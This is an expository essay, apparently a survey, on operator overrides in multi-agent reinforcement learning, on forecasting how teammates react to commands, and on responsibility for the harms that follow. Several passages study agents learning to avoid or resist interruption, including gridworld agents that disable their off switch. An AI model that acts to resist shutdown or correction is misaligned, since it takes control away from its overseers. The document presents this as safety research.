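2. For every agent i, the update to its table does not depend on θ:

P(Q⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ₊₁ = Q | Q⁽¹⁾ₜ, …, Q⁽ᵐ⁾ₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Q⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ₊₁ = Q | Q⁽¹⁾ₜ, …, Q⁽ᵐ⁾ₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Here m is the number of agents, s is the state, a is the action as agent i records it, and Q is any table the agent might have after the update. In words, once we know the current tables, the state and the action, also knowing how often overrides take effect doesn't help us predict what the agent will learn.

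The first condition explains why θ has to start below 1. If an operator overrode every agent at every step and the agents always obeyed, they would never try any other actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the agents explore enough if the probability of acting at random falls as c/log t and the probability of ignoring an override falls as c′/log t, where t counts the steps and c and c′ are constants no greater than 1. With c′ = 1, the agents still ignore about 7% of overrides after a million steps. This schedule allows for an operator who tries to override every agent at every step, and El Mhamdi and colleagues expect a faster schedule to be enough in practice. Even so, a car should probably learn in a simulator, because it will sometimes ignore the brake while it learns.

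### Learners that see every action

The second condition depends on the learning rule. El Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule neutral if it does not use θ and if the experience it learns from does not depend on θ, given the state, the joint action and the tables. Q-learning is neutral because it uses only the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Ordinary Sarsa is not neutral because it also learns from the next action, which the operator may have forced.

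A joint action learner observes what every agent did and keeps a separate estimate for each combination of actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such learners satisfy the definition if they use a neutral rule and explore enough. If Bob's car observes that Adam's car braked, it makes no difference who pressed the pedal, because the reward and the cars' next positions are the same either way. Overrides change how often Bob's car sees that combination of actions, but not what the car learns from each occurrence.

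Bob's car still has to choose an action, though. If it assumes that Adam's car will drive on normally, it will keep its distance. If it predicts Adam's car from how often it has braked before, the overrides still influence its choice, and it again has a reason to follow closely. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the second condition should then apply to everything the policy depends on, not just the tables.

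Joint tables also become very large. With ten agents and five actions each, a joint table needs nearly 10 million entries per state, while an agent that records only its own actions needs five.

### Learners that see only their own actions

Independent learners keep those smaller tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a simple game to show that a neutral rule no longer protects them. Agents a and b each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. At every step, the operator tries to force a to play 0 and b to play 1, and each obeys with probability θ. An agent that doesn't obey picks at random with probability ε and otherwise plays the action with the higher estimate.

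Suppose b currently prefers 1. When a plays 0, it earns 1 only if b ignores the override, acts at random and happens to pick 0:

P(a earns 1 | a plays 0) = (1 − θ) · ε/2

If ε is 0.2, this probability falls from 0.1 without overrides to 0.01 when θ is 0.9. How often the operator overrides agent b therefore affects what agent a learns about its own action, so the second condition fails.

The proof stops there, but the outcome gets worse if the game continues. With θ at 0.9, b plays 1 at least 90% of the time, so a learns to prefer 1. Because a plays 0 at least 90% of the time, b learns to prefer 0. If training and overrides then end together, a plays 1 and b plays 0, which is not even an equilibrium of the original game, and they earn nothing from then on.

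### Discarding experience from overrides

The repair also requires a signal that tells every agent, after each step, whether the operator overrode anyone. If so, the agents discard that step. In the game, a then learns only from steps on which b chose for itself, and a's chance of earning 1 by playing 0 returns to 0.1, its value without overrides. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration satisfy the definition once they discard these steps. The signal has to cover the whole team, because a signal that covered only Bob's car would never be triggered.

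Discarding the steps that contain an override loses little data if the operator steers only one agent. Overriding one robot on 5% of steps removes 5% of the team's experience. If the operator independently overrides each of 20 robots 5% of the time, at least one override occurs on 64% of steps, and the team must discard them all.

Discarding overridden steps can also introduce its own bias, as Orseau and Armstrong warned. Suppose an operator waits to see whether a robot skids on a wet floor, and marks the step as an override only if it does. Discarding the marked steps removes every skid from the record, and the robots learn that wet floors are safe. El Mhamdi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an override only replaces an action, and that the outcome then depends on the state and the joint action as usual.

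Even when both conditions hold, overrides can favour one equilibrium over another, because the agents practise some actions more than others. Suppose two joint action learners play the matching game and the operator often forces both to play 0. If each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the payoff, ten tries at both playing 0 raise that estimate from 0 to 0.65, while one try at both playing 1 raises its estimate to only 0.1. The agents will probably settle on 0. This satisfies the definition, because each update was the same as it would have been without overrides, but the operator has still chosen the team's convention, perhaps unintentionally.

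### Neural networks, memory and hidden information

These proofs cover agents that learn with lookup tables, where learning about one state doesn't change the entries for other states. In a neural network, the same parameters serve many states. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work, but warned that a network might overfit the states that overrides push agents into. They suggested learning more often from steps that come long after the last override.

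Very little work has followed this up. There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trains a team of neural-network agents, repeatedly overrides one of them, and measures what the others learn. The closest recent studies have a single learner.

The proofs also assume that every agent sees the whole state, yet operators often step in because they have noticed something the agents can't detect. Suppose an operator stops robot A whenever there is oil on a crossing, and the robots' sensors miss oil. Discarding the overridden steps leaves mostly steps from clean floors, so the whole team will overestimate how safe the crossing is. This happens even though the operator decided on each override before seeing its outcome.

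Overrides also affect the memory that an agent usually needs when it cannot see everything. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, trained a simulated drone to fly among ten other aircraft while a supervisor sometimes took over the steering. They excluded the overridden steps when updating the drone's choice of actions, but kept them for its value estimates and its memory. They compared pairs of flights that were identical except for an override. With a standard network, the drone collided after regaining control in 15% of pairs where the uninterrupted flight had no collision. The best of three new designs, which received a signal that the supervisor had replaced the last action and processed it separately, reduced this to about 4%.

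Wiping the drone's memory when it regained control increased collisions, because the wipe also removed useful information. These failures occurred within a flight, so they are not a learned habit like that of Bob's car. But they show that overrides can still influence an agent with a memory even when they are left out of policy updates. A teammate that remembers watching an override could have similar trouble, though Conrad and colleagues did not test this.

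### When an override carries information

El Mhamdi and colleagues treat overrides as something agents should learn to disregard. But if Adam brakes because the road is icy, Bob's car should learn to slow down on ice, and discarding those steps removes the evidence it would learn from. Bob's car also loses practice at responding to hard braking, since the car in front may rarely brake that hard unless Adam does it by hand.

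Langlois and Everitt found a similar drawback in two small test worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which aims for agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions. In one world, the agent can disable its off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Agents trained with Q-learning left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. In both worlds something replaces the agent's chosen actions, so a learning rule that ignores such replacements will ignore them whether they come from supervision or from damage.

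Another approach is for the agent to treat an override as evidence about its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent is unsure of its goal. The agent has a reason to keep its off switch working, because a person's decision to use it suggests that continuing would have been bad. That reason weakens if the person is irrational or the agent is overconfident. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) extended the game to two agents that can each ask a person to choose for them. In one version, under some conditions, an agent became more inclined to ask as the person became less rational. They calculated equilibria and left learning to future work, so their results don't show what an agent would learn from watching a person repeatedly correct its teammate.

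An agent may be able to use the information in overrides and still keep them out of its value estimates. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had people correct robots during training and gave the robots a bonus for the corrective actions. With a single value estimate, the bonus would spread back to the mistakes that made the person step in, and the robot would learn to repeat those mistakes. The researchers therefore based one estimate only on the task reward, and added a second that includes the bonus for the current action but uses the first to estimate future reward. Robots trained this way succeeded 10–50% more often than those trained by competing methods. A similar split might let Bob's car learn from Adam's braking without learning to prevent it, but Teegavarapu and colleagues trained only the robot that people were correcting.

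In the closest work with language models, *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) trained a model to work with a partner whose suggestions could be helpful or misleading. They argue that standard training does not teach a model to tell which suggestions will help. Their method penalizes the model when its response depends too much on whether its prompt includes a warning that the suggestion is useless. On a task about working out the weights of blocks, the method scored 14.06, and the next best scored 9.56. A moderate penalty worked better than a strong one, which made the model put consistency ahead of the task. However, the model was free to reject any suggestion and the partner never changed its policy, so the study did not test how a team adapts to overrides.

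Language-model agents could adapt to overrides even without further training, because many of them keep notes. If an operator keeps reverting one coding agent's work, a teammate might note that that agent's files are unreliable and avoid them even after the operator stops. Deleting notes made during overrides would roughly match El Mhamdi and colleagues' repair, but it would also delete any record of why the operator stepped in.

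## Predicting the response before giving the command

An operator would usually prefer to know how the rest of a team will react before giving a command. This requires forecasting what the unsteered agents would do and how the command would affect the outcome.

Self-driving car researchers call part of this task conditional behaviour prediction. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) frames it as the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" According to *INTERACT* (2026), most models that predict vehicle paths use only what has happened so far, not what the controlled car is about to do. Such a model can be very accurate and still give the same forecast whether the car brakes or accelerates.

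A model that takes the command as an input can still mispredict the command's effect. Suppose warehouse robots have only taken the route along the north wall when the main aisle was jammed. In the records, trips along that route coincide with slow deliveries, so a model trained on them may predict that diverting a robot there will slow deliveries, even though the jam caused both the detours and the slow deliveries. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the same point about driving, that taking actions as inputs is not enough for a model to identify how the world would respond to an action nobody chose.

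An operator has four main ways to make the forecast:

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Paired simulation** | A simulator and copies of the other agents' policies | The simulator or the copies are wrong |
| **Teammate modelling** | Records of how the others behaved | The command creates a situation that the records don't cover |
| **Asking a language model** | A transcript or description of the team | The model misjudges how the team would manage |
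| **Small live trials** | A real team and a way to undo the command | The harm is permanent, or a larger command works differently |

### Paired simulation

The operator copies the team's current state into a simulator twice, runs one copy with the command and one without, and compares the results. Chance affects each run, so the operator repeats this for M pairs. If Yₘ⁽¹⁾ and Yₘ⁽⁰⁾ are the outcomes of pair m with and without the command, then

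estimated effect = (1/M) Σ (Yₘ⁽¹⁾ − Yₘ⁽⁰⁾)

variance of the estimate = (1/M) [Var(Y⁽¹⁾) + Var(Y⁽⁰⁾) − 2 Cov(Y⁽¹⁾, Y⁽⁰⁾)]

Matching the randomness in the two runs increases the covariance term. If the same orders arrive at the same moments in both runs, and the same wheels slip, the two outcomes tend to rise and fall together, so most of the random variation cancels when we compare them. Suppose orders completed per hour have a standard deviation of 4 in either run. Estimating the effect to within a standard error of half an order takes 128 pairs of independent runs, but only 13 if matching raises the correlation to 0.9. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, report savings of more than tenfold for some simulations of disease.

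Most programmers try to match runs by starting them from the same random seed. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why this often fails. A typical program takes its random numbers in order from one fixed sequence. If a command causes one extra draw, every later event in that run gets a different number from the one it got in the other run. In their example, a vaccine has no effect, but the program still draws a number for each recipient to check whether it protected them, so the rest of the epidemic unfolds differently. The researchers warn that this noise can make a purely helpful measure seem to increase disease.

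Calculating each random number from the seed and the identity of the event, such as robot 7's choice of lane at step 40, prevents earlier events from shifting it. Buffalo and colleagues also describe a placebo check, in which the command adds random draws but changes nothing else. If the two runs differ, the matching has failed, although identical runs don't prove that it works. Without matching, the operator can still get a sound estimate of the average effect by averaging over many independent runs, but can't tell which robots the command affected in a given run.

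A bigger problem under partial control is that the operator rarely has copies of every agent's policy, though learned models can stand in for the missing ones. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) trains models of how drivers behave, changes one vehicle's planned path and simulates the others' responses. In its demonstration, the other vehicles hardly changed course because the model had learned that this vehicle did not influence them. The model may well be right, but the simulation cannot test this because it relies on the same model.

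### Helpful and harmful influence

*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated branches to train teams of agents to take actions that help a teammate a few steps later, as when one predator gives way so that another can reach the prey. For each sampled moment, a learned model of the environment predicts what follows from the action an agent took and from 64 alternatives. All the branches start from the same state, and the other agents take the same first actions in each. After that, every agent follows its current policy, so the teammates can react.

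The influence score of agent i is

cᵢ = Σₕ wₕ · average over j and k of ‖zⱼ(actual, h) − zⱼ(alternative k, h)‖

where zⱼ describes teammate j's predicted state h steps ahead (its position and health, for example), k runs over the alternatives, and the weights wₕ add up to 1. The main experiments look three steps ahead. The score is zero if none of the alternatives would have changed any teammate's future.

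A high score can also mean that the agent got in the way. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply the score by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the team's advantage at that step:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

r is the team's reward, V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated values of the states before and after the step, and γ is the discount factor. An agent with a score of 0.8 gets a bonus proportional to 0.72 if the gate is at 0.9, and to 0.08 if the gate is at 0.1.

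Teams trained this way won an average of 86.0% of their battles on six StarCraft maps. The best rival method, which looks one step ahead, won 78.1%, and the same learning algorithm without a bonus won 73.3%. In a predator-prey task, the full method scored 57.6, compared with 47.3 without the gate and 41.8 for the version that looked only one step ahead.

For an operator, the most useful results are about how far ahead such a model can predict. Yu and colleagues measured how well the predicted differences separated actions with large true effects from actions with small ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over three maps, the figure was 0.90 for three steps and 0.49 for ten. The win rate fell from 88.8% to 68.2%, below the teams' 75.6% with no bonus. Heavy noise in the predator-prey task similarly reduced separation to 0.54, and the version without the gate scored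 14.2, against 21.4 with no bonus. The full method, which includes the gate, reduced the harm and scored 22.8.

The gate evaluates the whole team's step, so an agent that obstructs a teammate can still earn a bonus if the others do well. Yu and colleagues tried giving each agent its own gate, but this did no better. An operator considering a particular command could avoid the problem by running the model with and without it and comparing the predicted team rewards, which would show directly whether the influence helps or harms. Both runs would still need the same random draws, because the paper's bound on the score's error assumes that the branches share the same randomness. Otherwise, agents that act partly at random could behave differently in the two runs by chance.

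### Inferring a teammate's type

An operator who has no copy of an agent's policy may be able to infer the agent's type from its past behaviour. Mirsky and colleagues describe a common approach in ad hoc teamwork, which is to list some possible types, each with its own policy, and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type after every observation.

Suppose a visiting robot is either a helper, which covers for an absent teammate with probability 0.9, or a loner, which does so with probability 0.2. The operator starts from even odds and sees the robot cover twice:

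P(helper | two covers) = (0.5 × 0.9²) / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.81/0.85 ≈ 0.95

The probability that it covers next time is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.87. If it doesn't cover, the probability that it is a helper falls to 0.72.

The list of types can come from an expert, from reinforcement learning or from data. One study that Mirsky and colleagues cite took its types from programs students had written for an assignment. Another method stores records of earlier teams and looks for the team that best matches the current one. Planners often draw a teammate's simulated actions from the inferred types, so type inference can supply the policies that a paired simulation lacks.

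A neural network can also learn its own description of a teammate. Wang and colleagues do this in POAM (policy optimization with agent modelling). Each controlled agent has an encoder that turns its own history of observations and actions into a list of numbers. During training, two decoders use those numbers to predict what every other agent is observing and how likely it is to take each action. The decoders' errors train the encoder to keep information that helps predict the other agents. The agent then chooses its action from its own observation and the encoder's numbers.

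Wang and colleagues also train the network that estimates future reward on the uncontrolled agents' experience. Those agents are more competent than the controlled ones at first, so their experience speeds up learning. Only the controlled agents' experience trains the policy.

The tests of POAM covered a predator-prey task and four StarCraft battles, with uncontrolled teammates from teams trained by five other algorithms. POAM ended with higher returns than every alternative in three of the five tasks. In the two largest battles, the same method without teammate modelling eventually did about as well. Both did worse with teammates that were not used in training, but POAM kept a significant lead in the same three tasks and a smaller one in the others. These new teammates came from the same five algorithms with different random seeds, so they were probably not very different from those used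 in training.

POAM's predictions also improved within an episode as it observed more of its teammates. But the decoders predict what teammates are doing now, given the agent's history. They don't take a possible command as an input, so forecasting a command's effect would require combining them with a model of what happens next.

### Teammates that change during a task

The Bayesian calculation above assumes that a robot's type never changes, so its estimate can be very slow to reflect a change. If the robot covers 20 times in a row and then becomes a loner, it must fail to cover 15 times before loner becomes the more likely type.

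A simple correction is to allow for a small chance of a switch before each observation. With a 5% chance, the probability that the agent is a helper levels off at about 0.985 after a long run of covers. One failure then lowers it to 0.65 and a second to 0.18. The correction also causes more false alarms, because a true helper fails to cover one time in ten.

An encoder like POAM's updates its description of teammates at every step, so in principle it could track a change in their behavior. Wang and colleagues did not test this, because they drew new teammates only at the start of each episode. Mirsky and colleagues describe a method by Xie and others that learns how a partner's strategy changes from one interaction to the next. That method suits a partner that adapts between tasks better than one that reacts halfway through a command.

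### When past behaviour cannot settle the question

Some types behave identically until the operator gives the new command. Suppose robot R has only ever left its packing station to recharge, and has always signalled that it was leaving. A visiting robot has covered for it every time. The visitor may be responding to the gap at the station or to the signal. Both explanations fit every past case equally well, so if they start at even odds, they remain there even after a thousand cases. If the operator now sends R elsewhere without a signal, the visitor will cover only if it responds to the gap.

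Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that past behaviour may not be enough to predict what an agent will do in a new situation, even if the agent is competent and its goal is known. In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the results of each for ordinary patients. The operator wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models the AI could have, which agree exactly on ordinary patients. With blood pressure fixed, one model predicts that treatment 1 will succeed 80% of the time and treatment 0 20%, while the other predicts 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. Both models fit the AI's past choices, so nobody can tell from those choices which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

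They also work out when past behaviour does rule out an action. Suppose the agent has no other information about the case, and the situation that the intervention creates made up a share q of past cases, whichever action the agent took. If action a succeeded in that situation at a rate sₐ and action b at a rate s_b, their condition for ruling out b reduces to

sₐ − s_b > (1 − q)/q

If the situation made up 80% of past cases, a must have beaten b by more than 25 percentage points. If it made up half or less, no difference is large enough. This assumes the agent always picks what its internal model predicts is best, which many trained agents don't do consistently.

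As with the sepsis records, more data of the same kind does not help. The operator needs to inspect the policy or observe the agent in the new situation.

### Asking a language model

*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model shown the transcript of a team of language-model agents can predict how the team would have done without some of its agents. The tasks were crafting items in a version of Minecraft (PlanCraft), office work (WorkBench), research in a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus) and programming (LiveCodeBench). Each team had four or five GPT-5.4 agents, which worked separately, as peers, under a coordinator, or under a coordinator while also talking to one another. The researchers ran the teams with every possible combination of agents removed, and compared the results with four models' predictions of whether each reduced team would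 succeed.

On PlanCraft, the judges were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because they predicted success when the team failed. Stronger models were not reliably better. Lu and colleagues scored the predicted success rates with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the true average. For teams of peers, GPT-5-mini scored 0.78 and the more capable GPT-5.4 scored −10.21. For teams under a coordinator, every judge scored below −11.

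The judges were better at ranking outcomes than at estimating them. For PlanCraft teams under a coordinator, the rank correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.67 to 0.80, not far below the 0.76 to 0.86 between repeated real runs. But the correlation was close to zero when the agents under the coordinator could also talk to one another. A judge may therefore help an operator choose which removals to test first, but its estimate of how well the team would do is a poor basis for a decision.

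Predictions were most accurate when the team's structure made the answer obvious. Only one agent in the programming team could write code, so teams without that agent always failed. The judges' predictions reflected this when the agents worked separately, with R² between 0.79 and 0.96. When the agents could communicate, the judges greatly overestimated the chance that a team without the coder would succeed.

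Some of this optimism may come from the prompt, which instructed the judge to disregard the removed agents and consider only the active ones. It did not ask how the active agents would have acted without them, and the active agents' messages in the transcript may already have drawn on the removed agents' work. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 also greatly overestimated teams whose members never communicated. Lu and colleagues tried giving the judge a detailed rubric, asking it to criticise and revise its answer, and taking a majority vote over three judgements, but none of these consistently helped. The method remains attractive despite its errors because judging every combination on PlanCraft cost about $27, compared with $705 for running them.

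The study also found that an agent's importance depends on what the operator does to it. Removing the coordinator did more damage than removing any other agent, but replacing its model with GPT-OSS-120B had little effect. In programming teams without a coordinator, removing the coder lowered its measured contribution to success by more than 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while improving its prompt added only 0.02 to 0.03. Lu and colleagues also tested two ways to choose one agent whose prompt they would improve. Teams succeeded 44.2% of the time when the researchers chose the agent by the effects of removal and 48.0% when they chose it by the effects of changing prompts.

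An agent's importance also depends on which outcome is measured. In a team of medical agents, replacing the specialists' model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethical reasoning score by 0.06. So an operator who has measured the effect of removing an agent still doesn't know what a new prompt for that agent will do, or how it will affect a different outcome.

### Small live trials

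An operator who can't predict a response well enough can observe it cautiously by giving the command in stages. One agent might receive it for ten minutes, then for an hour, before several agents receive it together. The operator decides beforehand what would end the trial and picks the times at random, as in the parcel example.

A successful small trial doesn't guarantee that a larger one will work. Stopping one parcel robot didn't reduce output, but stopping two halved it. When Lu and colleagues removed the agent that their measurements suggested the office team needed least, success rose by 3.5 percentage points and the team used 26.5% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes). Removing more agents made the team perform worse. A short trial can also mislead. In EXAM, one model's group looked much like the others after the first round but not after the second.

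Trials are riskiest when the operator can't undo their effects. Suppose each run of a command has some chance of causing permanent harm, such as deleting a customer's only copy of a file. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, the operator needs about 300 trials without harm. But if the risk is 1%, those 300 trials have a 95% chance of causing the harm at least once. For commands like this, the operator has to rely on simulation, test the agents on copies of the data, or have a person approve each irreversible step.

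Learning can also make a trial hard to undo. Unsteered agents may keep habits they learned in one stage, so the next stage would test a team that has already adapted. Restoring saved copies of the policies would solve this for the operator's own agents, but not for a visitor's.

### A worked forecast

Suppose the operator wants to send robot R from its packing station to the north wall for an hour. The operator has copies of the company's own robots but not of V, a visiting robot that may cover for R. A forecast could proceed as follows:

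1. **Say what would count as an error.** The operator will forecast the probability that V covers and the change in completed orders, and compare both with a simple forecast. For V that is a 50% chance of covering, and for orders it is no change.
2. **Check the records.** R has left the station twice, and V covered both times. From even odds between helper and loner, that gives a 0.87 chance that V will cover. R left to recharge on both occasions, though, so the records don't cover this command exactly.
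3. **Simulate each response.** In 20 matched pairs of runs where V covers, the command costs an average of 2 orders an hour. In another 20 where V doesn't cover, it costs 10. The expected loss is 0.87 × 2 + 0.13 × 10, or about 3 orders, but the operator should keep both figures, because a typical hour will be close to one or the other.
4. **Run a small trial.** The operator picks 20 similar hours over two weeks and gives the command in 10 of them, chosen at random.
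5. **Score the forecast.** For V's actions, the operator uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if V covered and 0 if not). For orders, the measure is the forecast change minus the measured change, with its sign, so that repeated optimism shows up.

Suppose V covers in 6 of the 10 hours, and the station completes 5.2 fewer orders an hour with the command than without it. The Brier score is (6 × 0.13² + 4 × 0.87²)/10 = 0.31. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The forecast for orders was too optimistic by about 2 an hour, although a forecast of no change would have been off by 5.2. The forecast should be scored on the change in orders instead of the total. If the station normally completes 100 an hour, a forecast of 100 would be only about 5% out but would miss the whole effect.

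The orders alone can't show that the forecast was wrong. If hourly totals have a standard deviation of 4, the measured difference has a standard error of 1.8, so a true loss of 3 could easily have produced a measured loss of 5.2. V's actions are better evidence, because a helper would have only about a 1% chance of covering six or fewer times out of ten.

Neither type on the list describes V, but the Bayesian update would not reveal this. V's six covers and four failures fit a loner even worse than a helper, so they raise the probability that V is a helper from 0.95 to 0.98. The operator could add a type that covers about 60% of the time, which would change the expected loss to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 orders. This new forecast matches the trial partly because the 60% came from the trial, so the operator should score it on fresh hours before giving the command for longer or to more robots.

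## Who is responsible when the unsteered agents react

In the earlier example, company A diverted its robot, and company B's robot swerved to avoid it and injured someone. Both companies helped cause the injury, which wouldn't have happened if company A hadn't diverted its robot or if company B had trained its robot to brake instead. Whether either company is to blame depends on what its people knew or should have known, and whether it has to pay depends on the law. Blame and legal liability don't always coincide. An employer is often liable for an employee's carelessness without having done anything wrong. An operator who gives a reckless command that hurts nobody deserves blame but usually owes no damages.

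Courts commonly test causation by asking whether the injury would have happened without the act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) explains why this test fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. If an arsonist drops a match just as lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned down the forest, then under the test neither caused the fire. The same problem arises whenever a team whose members cover for one another succeeds, because the team could often have succeeded without any one member.

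### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, handle redundant causes by asking how much else would have had to be different before the act made a difference. Their measure is

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the act. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six votes was necessary, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6. An act that is not a cause at all has a degree of 0. The degrees are not shares of a whole, since the six voters in the close election have a total of 6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at least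 qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

Blame also depends on what the person believed before acting:

degree of blame = Σ P(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks the live bullets are equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

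Sometimes the relevant beliefs are the ones a person should have had. The formula assigns no blame to a doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. The formula gives a much higher figure for a doctor who had done so and still prescribed the drug. It does not specify which set of beliefs to use. Chockler and Halpern also leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter for moral judgement. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) adds that the measures ignore utility, meaning how good or bad the possible outcomes are.

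### Credit among the parcel robots

Each of the three parcel robots normally delivers 4 parcels an hour towards the team's target of 12, but could deliver 6. If one stops, the other two speed up to 6 each and the team still delivers 12. Leave-one-out credit, which is the output a team loses when one member stops, is therefore 0 for every robot, and the total credit for the 12 parcels is also 0. The Shapley value instead averages what a robot adds over every order in which the robots could join. The first to join adds 6, the second adds 6 and the third adds nothing, so each robot gets (6 + 6 + 0)/3 = 4.

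By Chockler and Halpern's measure, A has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for meeting the target, because one other robot would have to stop before A's work became necessary. Each voter in a 3–0 win has the same degree. Chockler and Halpern suggest using these degrees to measure fault tolerance, since losing a part with a degree of 1 makes the system fail.

We get the degree of 1/2 by treating B and C's ability to speed up as part of the background. If the model has separate variables for their speeds, we can stop A while holding B and C at the 4 parcels each that they actually delivered. The team then misses its target with no other change, and A's degree rises to 1. Chockler and Halpern found the same increase in an example where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her degree is 1/2 if the model contains only the throws, and 1 if it also records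 whose rock hit.

They also consider ruling out unreasonable cases, such as a perfectly accurate throw that misses. For the robots, this would exclude cases where B and C ignore a shortfall, and A's degree would be at most 1/2. An investigator therefore has to decide whether the unsteered agents' reactions are a fixed feature of the team or could have gone differently.

### Two harmless commands

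Suppose two operators, Priya and Tom, have each tested a command on the team. Priya stopped A one day and Tom stopped B on another, and output stayed at 12 parcels both times. One afternoon they both give their commands, and the team falls 6 parcels short.

If either Priya or Tom had not stopped, the team would have met its target, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Leave-one-out would attribute 6 lost parcels to each of them, or 12 in total, although the team lost only 6. The Shapley value attributes 3 to each.

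If a third operator also stopped C, the team would deliver nothing, yet Priya's and Tom's responsibility for missing the target would fall to 1/2, because undoing any one stop would no longer be enough to meet it, just as changing one vote would not change the outcome of an 11–0 result. The answer is different for the loss of 12 parcels instead of 6, because each of the three stops would be necessary for that.

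If B keeps running, Priya's command causes no shortfall and her degree of responsibility is 0. If B also stops, it is 1. Her degree of blame is therefore the probability she gave to B stopping. If she and Tom each thought there was a 5% chance of the other's command, each has a degree of blame of 0.05, although each was fully responsible for the shortfall. But if a shared calendar listed maintenance on B that afternoon, her degree of blame might be 0.95, judged by what she should have known.

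When the other agents make up for one that was stopped, it is harder to say what Priya should have known. Suppose Tom stops B at noon. A and C speed up, so the output screen still shows 12 when Priya stops A at one o'clock. Output drops immediately, which makes her look like the only cause, but Tom's command had already used up the team's spare capacity. A screen that showed spare capacity would have warned her, so some of the blame may belong to whoever chose what the screen shows.

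### The responsibility gap

When everyone involved has so little blame, it may seem that nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that machines which go on learning in use can behave in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control, and that it would be unjust to hold these people responsible. Applied to a partly steered team, the argument is:

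1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could control and foresee it.
2. The operator could neither control nor foresee how the unsteered agents would react.
3. Nobody else could either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for what the reaction caused.

The first premise is too strict for some kinds of responsibility. We expect dog owners to answer for bites they did not predict. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with such machines. Maximilian Kiener proposes in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system caused, even after it has happened. A defender of the gap could reply that Matthias was asking whom we may fairly blame or punish, and that an explanation from someone who could not have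 prevented the harm doesn't answer that question. I think the reply is right about blame, but someone could still be answerable for the harm and owe compensation.

The second premise is often false because an operator only has to foresee the kind of reaction, not its details. Company A's operator didn't need to know which way the other robot would swerve to realise that it might swerve. An operator who can't predict the reaction can still run a simulation or a small trial, or decide not to give the command. But the premise is sometimes true, because Priya and Tom did run trials, and an unsteered agent's past behaviour may fit two explanations that imply opposite reactions to a new command. If operators were always to blame for giving a command without being sure of the reaction, almost nobody could steer part of a team without blame.

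The third premise is probably the weakest. Company B chose how to train its robot, and the warehouse's owner let two fleets share a floor without making them share notices of diversions. In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines*, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, some harms are blameless, and people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real problem is machines that are riskier than is acceptable. Their account of blame seems right about company B, though in a larger project the blame could be spread over dozens of people who each made a small and fairly reasonable decision.

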